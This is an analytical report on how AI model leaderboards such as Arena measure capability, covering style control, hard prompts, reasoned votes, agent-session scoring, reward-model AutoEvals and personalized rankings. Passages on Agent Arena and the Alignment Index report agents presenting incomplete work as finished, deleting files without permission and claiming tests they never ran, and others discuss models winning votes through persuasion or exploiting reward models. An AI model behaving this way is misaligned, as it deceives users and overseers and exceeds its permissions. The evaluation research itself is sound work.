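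A pattern in two models is weak evidence, and there are several other explanations. Developers had begun training models to reason before answering, which may have improved the answers themselves. The forecasters had fitted their line to few frontier models, so the true trend may never have been straight. Between May and July 2025, Arena also made style control the default, changed its interface and introduced new weights. Leading models in general were above the line, including those without a reputation for misleading people.

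Benchmark results suggest that real improvement in capability explains at least part of the rise in arena scores. Scores on OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified also rose steeply in 2025, and a model can't pass their tests by sounding convincing. Persuasion may also have contributed. Wen and colleagues found that training on approval could make small models better at defending wrong answers, and Caoui's estimates suggest that style accounted for a good part of the 2025 gain in users' satisfaction. Neither study measured how persuasive the leading models had become.

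Later scores make the original argument look weaker. The current leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, joined the ranking in late October 2026, for which the same line predicts about 1,601 points. It has 1,527, which is 74 points below a trend that models were beating a year earlier. Anyone who treats this shortfall as proof that capability has slowed should also treat the above-trend scores of 2025 as proof that it had sped up. It is safer to conclude that the line was a poor guide to how scores would develop.

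### Which readings hold up

The ranking supports the narrow claim that most visitors see little difference between the leading models on the questions they ask. This is useful to a firm with similar requests. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which Arena lists at a tenth of the leader's price, has 1,481 points and should still get about 43% of the votes against Gemini 4 Carbon. For routine messages and short explanations, many firms could reasonably choose the cheaper model.

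Capability itself has not converged. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 are almost level on Arena, but one completes twice as many freelance projects as the other. A firm choosing an agent to build software would miss that difference if it looked only at the text ranking.

The scores also don't show that frontier progress is slowing. The flat period lasted six months and ended with a new leader, and results on harder tests improved rapidly. It is plausible that chat answers to everyday requests improved less in 2026 than in 2025, but we can't tell from the votes whether developers are running out of improvements to make or visitors' questions are revealing fewer of them. Flattening results on difficult tasks that models still often fail, such as the freelance projects, would be better evidence of a general slowdown.

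Models may have gained votes by becoming more convincing as well as more capable, and the total score can't separate the two. Researchers could test for the effect of persuasion by checking whether newer models win more often when both answers are wrong.

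## Which changes to arenas bring votes closer to capability?

Style control corrects for part of the appeal of length and formatting. It can't correct for voters who don't notice that an answer is wrong, or distinguish between two models that both answer an easy question well. Since 2024, Arena and other groups have tried other changes, from harder prompts to scoring methods that don't use votes.

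### Harder prompts

Easy prompts shrink a better model's lead, so an obvious remedy is to count only votes on hard prompts. Arena uses a language model to check each prompt against criteria such as whether it is specific, needs specialist knowledge and involves solving a problem. A prompt that meets enough of these criteria counts as hard. Arena also has a category for prompts that seem to need an expert's depth, and occupational categories such as software and IT. All these categories are based on the prompt rather than the voter, so if a tax lawyer and a student copying out an assignment both ask expert-level questions about tax law, their votes count equally.

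LMSYS (2024) found that the 500 hard prompts in ArenaHard separated models more clearly than the older MT-bench, with narrower confidence intervals, and produced a ranking that agreed 89.1% with Arena's English ranking. Part of the clearer separation comes from the number of questions. MT-bench has only 80, and going from 80 to 500 narrows the intervals by a factor of about 2.5 even if the questions are no better. An AI model judged the answers, so the result doesn't show how people vote on hard prompts.

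In Arena's own votes, larger tasks such as web development seem to widen the score gaps between models. Scores are close on software and IT prompts, so choosing a technical subject does not have the same effect. On *DSArena*, where users upload their own data and compare two complete reports, Claude Opus 5 won 88.5% of its battles and led the second-placed model by 133 points.

But presentation mattered a great deal there too. When the researchers added features of the reports to the regression, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of figures multiplied a report's odds of winning by 1.68, and the same increase in tables multiplied them by 1.58. Those effects are worth about 90 and 79 Elo points, roughly double the effect of length on Arena. Extra words had no clear effect once the regression included the other features.

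The researchers also had three AI models judge 500 of the battles. In 37 of them, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in only 40.5% of these cases. In one survival analysis, the user preferred the report with the stronger charts, but two of the judges preferred the other because it handled incomplete follow-up properly and didn't treat a non-significant difference as proof that two groups were the same.

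With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 57%, and the "more correct" label came from AI judges, which can be wrong. Still, harder tasks give a capable model more room to win but also give voters more to check, so selecting hard prompts helps with the problem of easy questions but may leave more answers unchecked.

### Votes during ordinary use

A visitor who is only trying out Arena loses nothing by voting carelessly. Scale AI tried to give voters a reason to choose carefully. Its SEAL Showdown ranking uses comparisons that appear while people are chatting in the company's app. One answer comes from the model the person was already using and the other from a competing model, with both names hidden. People can decline the comparison before they see either answer. If they accept, the conversation continues from the answer they choose, so a careless choice may leave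 them with a worse answer to work from.

Each user needs a verified account and can have only one. People who made fewer than 20 comparisons account for 95.3% of the total, so a small group of enthusiasts can't dominate the ranking. The regression adjusts for length, formatting, loading time and any advantage the model already in the conversation has. With all three style controls applied, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth and GPT-5 Chat took the lead.

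People preferred long answers even when they had a use for the answer. The setting also made the prompts easier. Coding made up 12.4% of them and reasoning 4.0%, and most needed no more than a high-school or undergraduate education. The difficult prompts on which extended thinking helped Claude models were too rare to affect the ranking much. Showdown may therefore be a good guide to how models handle everyday chat, but not to what they can do at their best.

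Its users aren't typical of the public either, as 88.6% have a college degree and the median age is 31. Scale AI does not share the votes, or similar data less than 60 days old, with outside parties. This makes it harder for developers to train models to suit the voters' tastes, but also prevents outside researchers from checking the ranking.

### Making voters give reasons

Voters may look more closely at the answers if they have to justify their choice. *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) required voters to explain their choices in writing in a test of 15 models' social skills. The models played characters in awkward situations. In one, a founder whose company has just raised money meets a former colleague whose department faces cuts, and the model has to write the founder's next line and the thinking behind it.

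The judges were paid annotators who were given training and worked examples. They had to name specific strengths and weaknesses of both answers and could not make vague comments such as "more thorough". At least three people judged each pair, and the majority vote decided the result. Expert reviewers checked samples of every batch and discarded the work of any annotator whose pass rate fell below 75%.

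The winning answer was longer in only 51.05% of comparisons, against 72% of decisive votes in RSI Arena's first round. But a preference for length had little chance to appear in this test, because the instructions limited each reply to one to three sentences and the median difference in length between winner and loser was three tokens. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to the short answers and detailed criteria as well as the written reasons. To isolate the effect of the reasons, they would have needed a second group of annotators who judged the same answers without giving reasons.

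*DSArena* uses a lighter version of the idea, in which voters can optionally tick reasons for their choice. They did so in 1,751 of 2,038 battles, most often ticking "More complete" (60.9%) and "More accurate" (48.5%). The researchers then recalculated the ranking using only the votes with a given reason ticked. Claude Opus 5 led the overall ranking, but GPT-5.6 Sol came first among votes ticked "More accurate". A firm that cares mainly about accuracy might find the accuracy ranking more useful.

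A tick records only what the voter believed, though, and the 37 conflicting cases suggest that these voters often missed or discounted errors. Wu and Aji's crowd workers had the same trouble even when asked to judge accuracy separately. Reasons probably help most when someone checks them, as Social Arena's reviewers did, but checking is expensive. Social Arena spent $132,400 on 17,676 votes, or about $7.50 each. At that price, the 9.2 million votes in Arena's text ranking would have cost about $69 million.

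### Scoring what happens during a task

Agent Arena, which Arena launched in June 2026, does without paired votes. Visitors give a real job, such as fixing a program or researching a market, to an agent, meaning a model that can run commands, search the web and write files. The site picks the model at random and records what happens. Arena (2026) describes the five signals behind the first ranking:

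- **Confirmed success:** whether the user's last click on a task was approval or disapproval.
- **Praise versus complaint:** whether messages such as "looks great" outnumber those such as "this is broken".
- **Steerability:** whether the agent fixed a mistake to the user's satisfaction after a correction.
- **Bash recovery:** how many further commands the agent needed to recover after it caused an error on the command line.
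- **Tool hallucination:** whether the agent tried to use a tool that doesn't exist.

The site also records file downloads, but they are not among these five. For each signal, a model's score is

effect = average outcome with this model − average outcome across all models, weighted equally

If three models succeed in 70%, 60% and 50% of their tasks, their effects are +10, 0 and −10 percentage points. Choosing the model at random makes the comparison fair. If users chose, they might give their hardest jobs to the strongest model, which would then seem to fail more often. Arena averages the five effects and gives recent sessions more weight. On 13 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led at +12.19%, based on 1.8 million sessions with 49 models (Arena, 2026).

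Two of the five signals, bash recovery and tool hallucination, depend on how the computer responded, so pleasing the user can't improve them. The other three depend on the user, who may approve and praise a spreadsheet without noticing that its totals are wrong. Arena found that agents sometimes present incomplete work as finished, which it calls "bluffing", and a bluff that the user believed would count in the agent's favour. Users of agents have some advantages over chat voters, because they often work with the result over several turns and can easily notice when a program won't start.

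Scoring agents by counting their behaviour also led to errors that don't arise with votes. The first version of the steerability score covered only what agents did after a correction. An agent that made ten mistakes and fixed nine would have scored 90%, while one that made one mistake and didn't fix it would have scored zero. At the end of September, Arena began scoring every turn it could judge, so that getting something right the first time counts.

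The bash score had a similar flaw because it ignored sessions without errors. It also relied on simple rules that counted some empty search results as failures and missed errors hidden by other commands. Since 12 October, a language model has judged what each command was for and whether the agent was at fault, and the score counts failures per command. Many models changed rank as a result.

The new method is probably more accurate, but it adds an AI judge, and AI judges have their own biases. Arena (2026) reports that language models pick their own answers 70% more often than people pick them. That bias may matter less for a failed command than for an essay, because the judge has the error message as evidence.

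### How the agent ranking differs from the text ranking

In November, Arena introduced a new index that scores its agent results in points. The table compares the index's coding section, from Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), with the text ranking, both as of 22 November.

| Model | Place in text | Place in coding | Coding Index | Task completion | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 8 | 1 | 1,487 | 1,338 | $33.11 |
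| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 5 | 2 | 1,380 | 1,334 | $8.60 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) | Below 15 | 6 | 1,313 | 1,277 | $5.53 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1 | 7 | 1,291 | 1,293 | $2.17 |

The labels in brackets are effort settings, which control how much work a model puts into a task. Arena added Opus 5.5 to the text ranking at the lower High setting, where it scores 1,315 for coding.

Fable 5.2 is five points behind Opus 5.5 in Arena's text ranking but 107 points ahead in its Coding Index. The coding order matches the Remote Labor Index. The change of subject doesn't fully explain the difference between the two Arena rankings, because OpenAI had two of the top 15 places when people voted on text answers to software and IT prompts, and it has six in the Coding Index.

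The Coding Index, however, measures praise, steerability and reliability on the command line as well as task completion. On task completion alone, Fable 5.2 is only four points ahead of Opus 5.5 and is behind Claude Sonnet 5.5, so most of its overall lead must come from the other signals. Fable 5.2 also had more time, with a median of an hour per task compared with 17 minutes for Gemini 4 Carbon. A firm with simple coding jobs might reasonably choose Gemini 4 Carbon at a fifteenth of the cost.

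### Checking what users can't see

Several of Arena's newer measures are meant to catch faults that users are likely to miss. Since July 2026, Arena has published a ranking for its text and search sections that combines preference with factual accuracy (*Product Changelog*, 2026). This addresses the main complaint about votes more directly than style control does. In the jacket battle, it could penalise the answer of $96 even if every visitor liked it. It can help only with checkable claims, so it would leave votes on condolence letters unchanged.

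The Alignment Index, which followed in October, counts three kinds of failure by agents: unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. The first edition compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions, and GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the best. Newer generations generally did better, but Arena still found leading models deleting files without permission and claiming to have done checks they hadn't.

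A user who reads that all the tests passed has good reason to approve, but the session record shows whether the agent ran any, so the index can catch a lie that would have won a vote. There are 90,000 sessions to examine, so an AI judge presumably reviews many of them, and its mistakes become mistakes in the index. The index measures honesty and restraint more than capability, so an agent that attempted very little could do well on all three counts.

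In November, Arena described another method, in which AI agents judge an application by using it, clicking its buttons as a person would. Training a model with these verdicts as the only reward raised its score by 50 Arena points. This is encouraging if the gain reflects human votes, because it would mean people rewarded software for working even though nobody had trained the model to please them.

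### Reward models in place of voters

Human votes take days to accumulate. AutoEvals, which Arena introduced on 30 July 2026, produce a score in under an hour by replacing the voters with a reward model trained on millions of their past votes. Arena describes four steps:

1. Take real prompts from the site, with the answers that other models gave.
2. Have the new model answer the same prompts.
3. Have the reward model give each answer a number, and turn the difference into a fraction of a vote.
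4. Add these artificial votes to the human votes on other models and calculate the Arena score as usual.

The third step applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the numbers for the two answers instead of the models' strengths. If the reward model gives 0.5 to the short, correct answer about the jacket and 1.0 to the long, wrong one, the wrong answer receives 62% of the vote.

To test the method, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released later. The resulting ranking correlated above 0.98 with the ranking from human votes. In head-to-head comparisons, AutoEvals matched the voters' preference more than 90% of the time when the gap between models was over 10 points, and every time when it was over 15. AutoEvals are less reliable for close contests, such as the one for first place in November.

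These results show that AutoEvals predict votes well, so they also reproduce the voters' tastes. If voters strongly favored confident answers, a reward model that did not reflect this would have predicted their votes less well. Since Arena calculates the final score in the usual way, style control presumably still corrects for length and formatting, but it would not correct for confidence or flattery.

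Arena reports that its reward model predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than general-purpose models such as GPT-5 do. That isn't clearly an advantage for measuring capability. The AI judges in the *DSArena* study agreed with users only about two-thirds of the time, partly because they gave more weight to validation and statistical support and less to charts. A judge that disagrees with voters for that reason may be a better guide to correctness than the votes are.

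The speed of AutoEvals could also make it easier to tune models to Arena's voters. Arena suggests using AutoEvals to shortlist the most promising models from a large pool before a full test with voters. A developer with 50 private variants could then take an afternoon to find the one that best suits those voters. The same search may also pick out variants that exploit a weakness in the reward model.

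The same speed would make some useful experiments easy to run. Arena could give the reward model the same answer with and without headings, or a correct and an incorrect answer in the same style, and compare the scores. The differences would show which preferences the reward model had learned from voters. This is difficult to establish from votes on answers that differ in many ways at once.

### Rankings for one person

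A single ranking averages the preferences of people who want different things. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) used a public release of Arena votes from 2023, covering 20 models. They calculated a separate ranking for each of the 115 users with at least 25 battles and compared it with the overall ranking.

Individual users' rankings differed sharply from the overall ranking. With Bradley–Terry scores, the average rank correlation between the two was 0.04, close to no relationship, and it was below 0.1 for 57% of users. With Elo ratings updated after each battle, the average was 0.43. The researchers conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most users.

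Chance could explain much of the difference. The users averaged 59 prompts each, so a typical model appeared in only about six of each person's battles. The formula in *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a score based on six battles a standard error of about 140 points. If we assume that the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 110 points, even someone who shared the crowd's tastes exactly would produce a ranking that correlates with the crowd's at only about 0.6. The Elo result is not far below that.

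The gap between the two methods also points to noise, since both used the same votes. With so few battles, a Bradley–Terry fit can give an extreme score to a model that happened to win all two or three of its battles, whereas each battle can move an Elo rating by at most 32 points. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest instead that Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual taste. To test these explanations, researchers could split each person's votes in half and check whether the first half predicts the second better than the overall ranking does.

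People's needs surely differ to some extent. The researchers found large differences in what users asked about and how they wrote, and these features helped predict which models a person preferred. Rankings by type of task could capture some of these differences with far more votes behind each score. Arena already applies a similar idea in Max, a service that uses votes to send each prompt to the model predicted to handle it best.

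A ranking built from one person's votes would reflect capability more closely only if that person checked the answers. A programmer who runs the code before voting might get a very good guide to coding models, but someone who tends to vote for whichever model agrees with them would rank the most agreeable models highest.
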